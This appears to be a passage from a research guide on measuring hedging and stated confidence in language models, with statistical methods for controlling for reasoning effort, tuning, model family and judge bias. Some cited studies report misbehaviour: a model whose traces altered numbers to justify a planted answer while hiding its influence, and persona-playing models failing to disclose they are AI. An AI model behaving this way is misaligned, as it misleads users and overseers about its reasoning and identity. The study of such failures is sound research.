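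"Reasoning on" can mean 500 tokens or 50,000, and developers define "low" and "high" effort differently. Mei and colleagues estimated how many tokens OpenAI's three effort levels allowed and gave Claude matching budgets. But a model can stop well short of its limit, so the amount of reasoning may still differ.

Asking a model for reasoning of a particular length doesn't work well either. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B to keep within a stated token limit. On graduate-level science questions, raising the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

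Their solution is to match the traces by length after generating them. They ran OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on each question at low or medium effort and again at high effort, then cut the high-effort trace to the length of the lower-effort one. The model then had to answer from each trace. Answers from the lower-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate, though high effort could still be more accurate if the model was allowed to finish.

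When Carlon and colleagues stopped every run at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort advantage came from questions where only the lower-effort run had finished. When both runs were still reasoning, the differences were small and mixed, so the advantage doesn't mean that lower-effort reasoning is better token for token.

Whether a run finishes also affects confidence. The correct option had a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 20.9% to 36.0% of the completed lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the interrupted high-effort runs. The completed runs were right more often, but they could be extremely confident when wrong. Log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, penalises this heavily, rising from 2.3 at a probability of 10% to 9.2 at 1 in 10,000. The high-effort runs had better log loss in all eight comparisons, while the lower-effort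 runs had better Brier scores, which limit the penalty for any single answer, in seven.

These were token probabilities, but stated confidence and hedging could show the same pattern, because an interrupted model may express doubt that it would have resolved. For open models, Carlon and colleagues' recommendations can be adapted into four results to report at each stopping point:

- The share of runs that have finished with a correct answer.
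- Accuracy and expressed uncertainty when every unfinished run has to answer immediately.
- The same two measures for pairs in which both runs are still unfinished.
- Average stated confidence, separately for right and wrong answers.

The evaluator shouldn't match effort by selecting runs that happen to have similar lengths. A model tends to reason longest on the questions it finds hardest, and only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on the science questions were still going at 8,192 tokens. Selecting long runs from one model and ordinary runs from another would therefore compare their answers to different questions.

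With a closed model, she can instead run every available effort setting and use the reported token counts to compare models at the same reasoning length. Suppose model A averages 6,000 reasoning tokens at "high" and hedges in 18% of its answers. Model B averages 3,000 tokens at "low" and hedges in 22%, and averages 9,000 at "high" and hedges in 14%. Comparing the two "high" settings makes A seem to hedge more often, by 4 percentage points. But 6,000 tokens is halfway between B's two averages, and a straight line between them gives an estimated hedging rate of 18% for B, the same as A's.

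The straight line is an assumption, and testing more settings would make it safer. Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison using cost or running time instead. If one model's lowest setting uses more reasoning than the other's highest, the two can't be matched, and she should report both sets of results without ranking the models.

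## Controlling for how heavily a model was tuned

Two models can both show their full reasoning and still express different amounts of doubt because their developers tuned them differently. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose full traces were both available. Claude had more extensive alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. The paper suggests this may affect Claude's calibration and the signs of uncertainty in its traces.

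### Why two models can't identify the cause

The models answered 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test that covers many subjects, and 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH set. They also stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained a hedge and correlated it with accuracy.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
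|---|---|---|
| HLE: accuracy | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| HLE: calibration error | 78.1% | 84.6% |
| HLE: correlation between hedging and accuracy | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Omni-MATH: accuracy | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Omni-MATH: calibration error | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| Omni-MATH: correlation between hedging and accuracy | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Traces with more hedging led to wrong answers somewhat more often, but the link was weak for both models, and for Claude on HLE it could be due to chance.

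Claude's calibration error was higher by 6.5 points on HLE and 8.9 on Omni-MATH. The transparency regime can't explain this gap, because both models' traces were visible. If Claude's trace had been hidden, an evaluator could easily have attributed the same gap to the regime.

The two models differ in many ways besides alignment training. For instance, Claude generally wrote longer traces. Claude also had the higher error, but with only two models, even an exact measure of tuning intensity wouldn't show whether alignment training raised or lowered that error.

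The results also allow a rough estimate of each model's average stated confidence. This average equals accuracy plus calibration error if both models were overconfident at every confidence level and the calibration error weights each level by its number of answers. That gives about 87% for DeepSeek-R1 and 94% for Claude on HLE, and 93% and 98% on Omni-MATH. Claude's average would therefore be 5 to 7 points higher, and this difference is more useful for this comparison than the calibration gap.

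### Recording tuning intensity

A label such as "heavily aligned" is too vague to control for. The evaluator should record which training stages a model went through, how much training each one involved, how far the model moved from its base model, and whether any reward or filter was applied to the reasoning trace.

The amount of tuning matters because confidence can change considerably within a single stage. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and checked after each one how well various confidence scores ranked the answers. The ranking worsened by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Which score was most reliable also changed with the number of epochs.

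The usual measure of distance from the base model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the tuned model, π₀ is the base model, x is the prompt, and the sum runs over every possible output y. Nobody can list every output, so the evaluator samples outputs from the tuned model and averages log π − log π₀ over them. She should divide by the number of tokens, or models with long traces will seem to have moved further from their base models.

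Suppose the next word can only be "probably" or "certainly", and the base model gives each a probability of 50%. If the tuned model gives "certainly" 90%, its KL divergence from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. If it gives "probably" 90% instead, the divergence is the same. KL divergence therefore measures how far tuning moved a model, but not whether the model's wording became more or less doubtful.

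A developer can limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting checkpoint by penalising divergence. Olmo 3 was trained without this penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, so an evaluator would have to measure how far its checkpoints moved.

Rewards can act on the reasoning trace directly, as DeepSeek's harmlessness reward did. Filtering the training data can have a similar effect. When Alibaba prepared the data for Qwen3's first fine-tuning stage, it removed traces that showed guesswork, which may have taught the model to express less doubt.

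Some developers might also reward models for stating well-calibrated confidence, and this needs a separate entry in the record. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models trained this way. Their average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although their accuracy was 39.1% lower. A reward for good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will express more doubt when it should.

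An evaluator can find out much less about closed models than about open ones.

| What to record | Open weights, checkpoints and data | Open weights only | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Yes | Usually, from the developer's report | Only what the developer describes |
| Amount of training | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| KL divergence from the base model | Yes | Only if the base model is public | No |
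| Rewards or filters on the trace | Yes | If the developer discloses them | If the developer discloses them |

Open weights aren't always enough to calculate the divergence. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3-32B has no public base model. For a closed model, the evaluator would need the base model and the probabilities both models assign to the same text.

### Matched checkpoints before and after reasoning training

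Comparing two versions of one model controls for developer and base model. Gani and colleagues compared two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with versions of each that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. They tested the models on competition mathematics problems (AIME) and graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA). Each table cell gives the values before and after fine-tuning.

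| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from token probabilities | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 900 → 9,600 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 800 → 8,100 |

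Decisiveness fell in all four comparisons, by 0.16 to 0.38. Because Llama's confidence rose on SuperGPQA while its decisiveness fell, its faithfulness score based on hidden states dropped from 0.821 to 0.529. Qwen's confidence from token probabilities fell by about 0.09, so a small part of its drop in decisiveness may have been justified.

A difference in decisiveness of less than 0.38 between a model with visible reasoning and one with hidden reasoning is no larger than a gap found between two versions of the same model. Many gaps between models will be well below 0.38. For example, QwQ-32B and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 0.628 and 0.717, a difference of 0.09.

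This yardstick is too wide for comparing answers because tuning wasn't the only thing that changed. The tuned models' outputs were about 8 to 11 times as long. The judge also scored the reasoning trace when there was one and the whole output otherwise, so it scored text written for a user from the chat models and presumably the trace from the tuned models. Part of the drop may come from this difference in what was scored. Evaluators comparing answers should instead score the answers of matched checkpoints and use the resulting range.

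### When distillation makes a model sound surer

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can also make it sound more certain. Gani and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a model that had the same base but was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Qwen3-8B's token probabilities indicated very high confidence, but its traces sounded much more doubtful. The distilled model sounded more certain and its token probabilities indicated lower confidence, so its wording matched its confidence more closely. It scored 0.785 for faithfulness on HLE and 0.793 on a set of legal questions, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.546 and 0.586.

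Training on DeepSeek-R1 traces was associated with lower decisiveness in the Llama and Qwen2.5 pairs but higher decisiveness in the Qwen3-8B pair. This is probably because Qwen3-8B already had reasoning training, while the chat models in the other two pairs did not. An evaluator therefore can't correct for reasoning training by adding a fixed amount to every model's decisiveness.

A distilled model is also a poor substitute for its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 and its student expressed different amounts of doubt despite similar faithfulness scores on SuperGPQA, so Gani and colleagues warn against using such students as stand-ins. The same caution applies to studying a closed model through an open one trained on its outputs.

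### More doubt, but little information about mistakes

The extra doubt that comes with reasoning training might still be useful if it appeared when the model was wrong. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 small open-weight models from seven families, some trained to reason and some not. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 responses to text and image questions for nine behaviours, including "uncertainty acknowledgment", which covers expressions of doubt, ambiguity or confusion.

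Depending on the question set, this behaviour appeared in 25–85% of the reasoning models' responses and 4–28% of the others', an increase of 3 to 7 times. To see whether it predicted correctness, the researchers calculated

lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

Responses that acknowledged uncertainty were wrong more often, with a lift of −13.9 percentage points on text questions and −16.1 on image questions. But hard questions produce both doubt and mistakes. To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B and compared responses to the same problem. In the version without reasoning training, accuracy was 9.4 points lower when the response expressed doubt. In the reasoning version, it was only 0.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

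The same expression of doubt can be a modest warning of error in one model and nearly useless in a related model that was tuned more heavily. Even if two models hedge equally often, an evaluator can't assume that their hedges are equally informative.

The increase of 3 to 7 times probably overstates how much more inclined the reasoning models were to express doubt. GPT-4o gave each response a single yes-or-no label, and a longer response has more chances to get a "yes". Counting the traces that contain a hedge has the same bias. If an ordinary response has a 10% chance of getting a "yes", one eight times as long with the same density of doubt has a 57% chance, so length alone could account for an increase of nearly six times.

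Reasoning training did not make well-judged confidence more common. On one mathematics set, GPT-4o judged that certainty matched the strength of the reasoning in 66.1% of the reasoning models' responses and 67.9% of the other models' responses. Across all the text questions, the responses it judged to match were correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. This gap is suspiciously large, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer with each response and may have relied on it to judge the confidence.

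### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "I don't know"

Models that express more doubt in their reasoning may still decline fewer questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and with versions of the fine-tuned models given further reinforcement learning. The table shows the three 32-billion-parameter models, all built on Qwen2.5. FreshQA, like SimpleQA, tests factual knowledge.

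| | Chat model | Fine-tuned on traces | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | 39.4% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| GPQA calibration error (ECE) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SimpleQA calibration error (ECE) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| SimpleQA and FreshQA questions not attempted | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

The fine-tuned model attempted nearly every question, but it was right on only 3.7% of the questions the chat model had declined. Those extra attempts don't fully explain its worse calibration on facts, because its ECE was also higher on the questions both models attempted (0.640 against 0.591).

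Reasoning training may not have erased the habit of admitting ignorance, because the fine-tuned model started from the Qwen2.5 base model, not the chat model. General chat training may have taught the chat model to decline, in which case the reasoning model never acquired the habit. An evaluator needs to know the order of the training stages to distinguish these explanations.

The improvement on GPQA has a simpler explanation. If all three models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence was between 80% and 85%. Calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which barely changed.

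Two later studies seem to contradict Zeng and colleagues on which method helps calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tuned a small Qwen3 model in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning reduced calibration error only slightly, and mostly by making the model more accurate. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning cut calibration error to about 7% on a test of common sense. After reinforcement learning, most confidence scores were still close to 1, much as in the untuned model.

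Much of the disagreement probably arises because "fine-tuning" refers to different kinds of training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* uses the term for training on final decisions without reasoning, whereas Zeng and colleagues studied models trained to imitate long reasoning traces. The evaluator should therefore record what a model was fine-tuned on as well as the name of the method.

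Tuning also affects how reliable an estimate of intrinsic confidence is. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate a stronger model's traces, one was trained by reinforcement learning, and one by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own attempts and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

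The researchers measured each model's confidence from token probabilities just before it began reasoning, and checked whether confidence was higher for problems the model went on to solve. The average AUROC was 0.644 for on-policy distillation, 0.526 for fine-tuning and 0.320 for reinforcement learning. A score of 0.320 is well below chance, so the reinforcement learning model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail.

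Confidence over the complete trace gave a different ranking. When the researchers took a vote among only the most confident tenth of traces, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement-learning model but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for the fine-tuned one. So if an evaluator uses token probabilities to compare the faithfulness of differently tuned models, some of the gap may arise because the estimator works better for one model than for another.

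### A ladder of public checkpoints

To find out which training stage changes expressed doubt, an evaluator can test a ladder of checkpoints, the versions of one model saved after each stage. Olmo 3 offers two convenient ladders with 7 billion parameters. The table also shows how each stage affected the variety of meaning among repeated answers, as a percentage of the base model's, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

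| Stage | Think: training | Think: change in variety | Instruct: training | Instruct: change in variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3 million reasoning traces | −62 | 2.2 million examples without traces | −38 |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of responses | −4 | 260,000 pairs of responses | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | +4 | Same method as Think | −5 |

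The Instruct ladder starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so its first stage restored some of the variety that Think had lost. Six other models skipped the first two stages, going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and kept 93% of the variety on average.

This loss of variety matters because an evaluator may use agreement among samples to estimate intrinsic confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 6 of 10 samples before a training stage and in 9 of 10 after it, while its decisiveness stays at 0.6. Its faithfulness score falls from 1.0 to 0.7, although its wording hasn't changed. Some of the extra agreement may reflect better answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in Think. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained when only correct responses were counted, so the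 removal of mistakes explained little of it.

The evaluator should ask every checkpoint the same questions, score only the answers, and report hedging, stated confidence and refusals after each training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists other sets of public checkpoints she could use: Olmo 2 at four sizes, Olmo 3.1 at 32 billion parameters, and Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. It also records the exact version of each file, which is sensible because a developer can replace a checkpoint without changing its name.

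The base model is awkward to include in the comparison because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. Arav Dhoot, who tested four Olmo 3 checkpoints, had to show the base model three worked examples in the prompt, and many of its traces still repeated the question over and over. It is safer to begin with the first fine-tuned checkpoint.

Dhoot planted a wrong answer in the data attached to each of 100 questions and checked whether the reasoning traces disclosed its use. After fine-tuning, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the planted one was different, and chose the planted one with apparent reluctance. After preference training, this open self-doubt disappeared, and the model instead changed numbers or reinterpreted the question in its traces until the planted answer seemed right. Among responses that followed the planted answer, the share that hid its influence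 rose from 43% to over 50%. The case is unusual because the questions contained a trap, but it suggests that preference training can remove doubt that fine-tuning had left visible.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested how often successive Tülu 3 checkpoints declined to answer questions that had no definite answer. Fine-tuning made the models worse at declining more than any other stage did, and afterwards they declined much less often when a question left out necessary information. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also made them worse at declining.

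Neither study measured stated confidence or its calibration at each stage. Doing so would be fairly cheap, because the checkpoints are free to download and small enough to run on modest hardware. The existing results show that expressed doubt doesn't rise or fall steadily with more training, so an evaluator can't match a closed model to one of these stages by guessing that its developer tuned it "more".

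### Sensitivity analysis for closed models

For a closed model, the evaluator can ask how large the effect of tuning would have to be to change her conclusion. She takes the largest difference between any two checkpoints on an open ladder, T, and applies it in both directions:

range = observed gap ± T

In the earlier example, the closed model hedged in 25% of its answers and the open model in 20%, a gap of 5 points. Suppose she runs a ladder on the same questions and finds hedges in 31% of answers after fine-tuning, 19% after preference training and 22% after reinforcement learning. T is then 12 points, so the gap could be anywhere from −7 to 17 points once she allows for tuning. The 5-point margin of error from sampling widens the range to −12 to 22, so she can't say which model would hedge more if both had the same tuning. If the gap were 30 points, the range would be 13 to 47, and she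 could say that the closed model would hedge more.

T should cover only the stages in which the two models might differ. If both are reasoning models, the full drop from a chat model to a reasoning model is too large an allowance. Different ladders will give different values of T, so she should run at least two and use the largest.

Even that may be too small, because closed models are usually much larger than the models on public ladders and may have gone through stages that no public ladder includes. She should also report the tipping point, the smallest tuning effect that would erase the gap. Here it is 5 points, less than half of what the ladder produced. Readers who think the closed model's tuning was more extreme can then judge the result. If a developer says that it rewarded calibrated confidence, a ladder without such a stage gives no sensible value for T, so she can report only the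 tipping point.

She should choose the ladders and the rule for calculating T before looking at the closed model's results. Otherwise she might conclude that the model was heavily tuned because it rarely hedges, then use that tuning to explain why it rarely hedges.

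## Controlling for model family

Developers decide how much of a model's reasoning outsiders can read, and they usually apply the same policy to a whole model family. An evaluator who compares models with visible and hidden reasoning is therefore also comparing one small group of developers with another, and any other difference between the groups can look like an effect of whether the reasoning is visible.

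If she compares only the answers, the regime can affect them only indirectly. A developer that plans to publish its traces may train them to suit readers, and the different reasoning may then change how the answers are worded. That effect would be hard to separate from the effects of the developer's other practices.

### Why more questions don't help

Models from the same family can behave very similarly. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, Diep (2025) told 16 open-weight models to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician, then asked them questions such as how they had acquired their expertise. Another model judged whether each response disclosed that an AI had written it. In Diep's figures, revised in September 2026, the two Mistral models disclosed this in 14% and 15% of responses, the two Gemma models in 33% and 35%,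 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in 65% and 70%. The larger model in each pair had at least three times as many parameters as the smaller, so matching models by size would not have removed the differences between families.

The study measured disclosure of AI identity, not expressed uncertainty, but hedging may well cluster by family too. If it does, asking more questions soon stops improving the comparison. Suppose the evaluator tests k families in each regime, with one model per family and n questions per model. The standard error of the gap between regimes is

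SE = √[(2 / k) × (σ² + s² / n)]

Here σ is the spread of hedging rates among families with the same regime, and s is the spread of single answers. Suppose σ is 10 percentage points and about 20% of answers contain a hedge, which makes s 40 points. With three families per regime and 500 questions, the standard error is 8.3 points. Increasing the number of questions to 50,000 lowers it only to 8.2, while keeping 500 questions and using twelve families per regime lowers it to 4.1.

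The 5-point margin of error calculated earlier for two models accounted only for the choice of questions. It is appropriate for a claim about those two models, but far too narrow for a claim about visible and hidden reasoning in general.

### A permutation test across families

A permutation test shows how little a few model families can establish. The evaluator reduces each family to one number, such as the share of answers with a hedge, and calculates the difference between the averages for visible and opaque families. She then reassigns the visible and opaque labels in every possible way. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

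Suppose three visible families hedge in 12%, 15% and 18% of their answers, and three opaque families in 25%, 28% and 31%. There are 20 ways to label three of the six as visible. Only the real labelling and its exact reverse produce a gap of 13 points between the group averages, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and it would still be 0.10 if the gap were 60 points.

| Families in each regime | Possible arrangements | Lowest two-sided p-value |
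|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With four families in each regime, the p-value can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the two groups don't overlap. If even one visible family hedges more than one opaque family, the p-value is at least 4/70, or about 0.06.

A permutation test that shuffles individual models rather than whole families would treat three similar models as three separate pieces of evidence. With three models from each of six families, nine visible and nine opaque, the test allows 48,620 arrangements and a p-value as low as 0.00004, but nearly all of those arrangements split families between the regimes.

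Even with families as the unit, the test is valid only if every arrangement would have been equally likely had the regime made no difference. Random assignment would guarantee this, but nobody assigned the regimes at random, so the evaluator has to assume that the families are exchangeable. This means that whatever leads a developer to hide its traces is unrelated to how much its models hedge. That assumption is doubtful, because developers that hide traces may also build larger models or use more preference training. Without exchangeability, a low p-value still shows that the two groups differ more than most arbitrary groupings of the same families would, but it can't identify the regime as the cause.

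### Pairs of models from one developer

There are four main remedies, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

| Remedy | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An open and a closed model from one developer | Holds the developer fixed | Size, age, tuning and reasoning effort |
| One developer's models before and after it changes what it discloses | Holds the developer fixed | Everything else that changed between versions |
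| Leaving out one family at a time | Shows whether a single family produces the gap | Anything the families in one regime share |
| Random effects for families | Widens the margin of error to allow for differences between families | Anything the families in one regime share |

OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-6 models are an obvious pair, since anyone can read the traces of the gpt-oss models but not those of the GPT-6 models. However, the gpt-oss models came out in August 2025, long before the GPT-6 models, and are probably much smaller. Google's Gemma and Gemini models might form another pair, but Diep lists the Gemma 3 models as non-reasoning, so comparing one of them with a Gemini model that reasons would change two things at once.

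The evaluator also needs model pairs from several developers. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ ways to swap the labels within pairs, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. Three pairs give 0.25, and she needs at least six to get below 0.05.

Pairing models can reverse a conclusion, as it does in the study of expert personas. In the revised figures, the five reasoning models disclosed that they were AI in 47% of responses on average, compared with 32% for the eleven others. But within the two pairs of equal-sized models, the reasoning models disclosed this less often. These pairs compare reasoning with no reasoning, rather than two regimes of reasoning visibility.

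| Pair | Non-reasoning version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Instruct and Thinking) | 73.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 74.2% | 17.6% |

The overall averages are misleading mainly because reasoning models were unevenly spread across families. Both OpenAI models reason and disclosed a lot, while none of the Llama or Mistral models reason and they disclosed very little.

The first version of the study gave nearly the same figures for Qwen, 72.5% and 24.1%, but put DeepSeek at 73.6% and 33.2%. Diep later replaced R1's responses, after an audit in a follow-up experiment found reasoning text mixed into the responses of R1 and one other model. In the new run, only R1's final answers reached the judge and the later turns of the conversation. The judge's instructions also changed, but this probably explains little of R1's 16-point drop, because V3's responses stayed the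 same and its figure moved by less than a point under the new instructions. Even a well-matched pair of models can therefore give a misleading result if the judge receives different parts of their output.

The first version also included a Llama 4 pair, with Maverick (400 billion parameters) as the reasoning model and Scout (109 billion) as its counterpart. The revised version lists both as non-reasoning, so the 5-point difference between them can't be attributed to reasoning. Even the Qwen and DeepSeek pairs don't isolate the effect of reasoning, since Diep notes that the reasoning versions may have had different safety training.

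### Before and after a change in disclosure

Anthropic let outsiders read the full reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but returns only summaries for its later models. Comparing answers from models before and after that change would keep the developer the same, but the later models also had new training, which may have changed how they hedge.

A researcher can estimate the effect of a new version from another developer that released new models over the same period without changing how much of their reasoning it showed. Suppose hedged answers fall from 30% to 22% at the developer that began to hide its traces, and from 28% to 23% at the other. The estimated effect of hiding the traces is then −8 − (−5) = −3 points. This calculation makes the strong assumption that both developers' models would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The researcher could test it on earlier versions, from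 before either developer changed how much reasoning it showed. If hedging was already falling by 3 points more per version at the first developer, there would be no reason to attribute the difference to hiding the traces.

### Leaving out families, and random effects

The simplest check is to leave out one family at a time. Suppose three visible families hedge in 18%, 20% and 22% of their answers, and three opaque ones in 19%, 21% and 41%. The average gap is 7 percentage points. It falls to zero without the family at 41%, but stays between 6 and 11 points if any other family is left out. The evaluator has found one unusual family and should report that instead of a difference between regimes.

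A regression with random effects uses all the data at once. In the usual notation, a suitable one is

hedged ~ regime + (1 | family) + (1 | model) + (1 | question)

The term (1 | family) gives each family its own baseline and treats these baselines as draws from a common distribution. The regression then compares the regime effect with the spread among families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, uses such a term and a second one that lets the effect of model size vary between families. According to the paper, a regression without these terms would treat correlated results as independent and produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

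The choice of random effects also determines how far the conclusions extend. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models and treats the questions as random but the models as fixed, so its conclusions can extend to similar questions but not to other models. An evaluator who wants to generalise about regimes needs to treat families as random too. The paper reports that a mixed-effects model can change which ranking claims a reader should believe, and uses its own first attempt to show what happens when the random effects are wrong.

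If every family has only one regime, an analyst who gives each family a fixed baseline can't separate the regime effect from the baselines, because "DeepSeek" and "visible", for example, describe the same answers. Random effects avoid this only by assuming that a family's baseline is unrelated to its regime, which is much the same assumption that the permutation test needs.

Random effects also work less well with few families. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models across 54 languages, uses them for combinations such as model and language because they pull poorly supported estimates towards zero, whereas fixed effects would overfit. With six families, this pull can be a problem because the regression may estimate the spread among families as close to zero and then treat models from one family as nearly independent again. The evaluator should report the estimated spread and run the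 permutation test as a check.

### Models with two lineages

All these methods require the evaluator to assign each model to a family. Distillation makes this harder because a distilled model inherits from both its base model and its teacher. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has a base model from Alibaba and a teacher from DeepSeek, so it is related to both families whichever one the evaluator chooses.

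In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied confident and doubtful phrases in the traces of four reasoning models. Three of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family: two were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the third, QwQ-32B, is Alibaba's own reasoning model. Only gpt-oss-20b comes from a different family, so a pattern found in all four models is closer to two independent observations than to four.

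To avoid counting related models twice, the evaluator can record each model's base and teacher and group together any models that share either. This can weaken the test. Olmo 3 Think was trained on traces from both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, so including it would merge DeepSeek, Qwen and Olmo into one group. Against three opaque families, that leaves four possible arrangements and a lowest p-value of 0.25. Dropping Olmo and keeping DeepSeek and Qwen apart gives ten arrangements and a lowest p-value of 0.10. Closed models may have undisclosed teachers, so even these counts could be too high.

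### One hedge list for several families

A fixed list of hedges can detect more of one model family's expressions of doubt than another's. Suppose two families each express doubt ten times per thousand words, but one tends to write "maybe" and "hmm" while the other more often writes "I can't confirm this" and "that depends". A list based on the first family's traces might catch eight of that family's ten expressions of doubt but only five of the second's, which would make the first family look much more doubtful.

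Zhang and colleagues therefore built a separate list for each model. They collected human-sounding phrases from that model's traces, kept those whose frequency best predicted whether the answer was right, and sorted them into confident and uncertain phrases. For gpt-oss-20b, "wait" was the most predictive and "so" was almost useless.

They also tested how well the phrases separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong, then repeated the test after dropping a random half of the phrases. Accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 80.6% for gpt-oss-20b, but from 82.3% to 51.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. An incomplete list of phrases can therefore weaken the results much more for one model than for another.

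These lists are poorly suited to comparing expressed uncertainty because they contain any words and phrases that predicted success or failure. "I believe" and "plausible" count as confident, while "messy" and "complicated" count as uncertain, even though calling an equation messy doesn't express doubt about the answer. The method also works only on full reasoning traces.

When comparing answers, the evaluator can keep one definition of a hedge and let the list of phrases vary by family. She should have people mark the hedges in a sample of each family's answers, then check what share the list catches. In the example above, the list catches 80% of one family's hedges and 50% of the other's. Dividing the counts of eight and five by those shares gives ten hedges for each family.

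### The same hedge in different models

Two models may use the same word with different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) came close to testing this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told 13 models to hedge their answers to 11 sets of questions, with reasoning off or at its minimum. They estimated the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from its consistency with 20 further responses, then averaged these estimates for each hedge.

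All seven of their measures concern the stability of hedges within one model, so none formally compares a phrase's meaning across models. But their examples allow a rough comparison. On PopQA, a set of questions such as who wrote a book or directed a film, "likely" went with an average confidence of 0.63 in Qwen3-32B and 0.81 in GPT-5. The two models may have used the word on different questions, which could explain some of the gap.

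GPT-5's confidence wasn't always higher. On a set of science exam questions, sentences without any hedge corresponded to a confidence of 0.99 in Qwen3-32B and 0.74 in GPT-5. An evaluator therefore can't adjust for the model by adding a constant.

The type of question mattered even more than the model. For Qwen3-32B, "likely" ranged from 0.57 on difficult factual questions to 0.96 on the science questions. The ranking of hedges was also unstable across question sets. The average correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings was 0.88 when unhedged sentences counted as a category but only 0.27 without them, so most of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

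An evaluator who wants to infer a model's confidence from its words would need a separate scale for each model and type of question. To compare expressed uncertainty, she should use one scale for every model, because a reader interprets "likely" the same way whichever company trained the model.

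## Controlling for the judge's bias

An evaluator usually needs a judge to grade correctness and to score uncertainty, for example by deciding whether an answer contains a hedge. The correctness grades are used to calculate calibration scores and to check whether hedged answers are wrong more often. If the judge makes mistakes in scoring uncertainty, a model will seem to express more or less doubt than it does. Mistakes in grading correctness don't change the measured amount of doubt, but they will make that doubt seem to match the model's errors better or worse than it does.

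### Grading hedged answers

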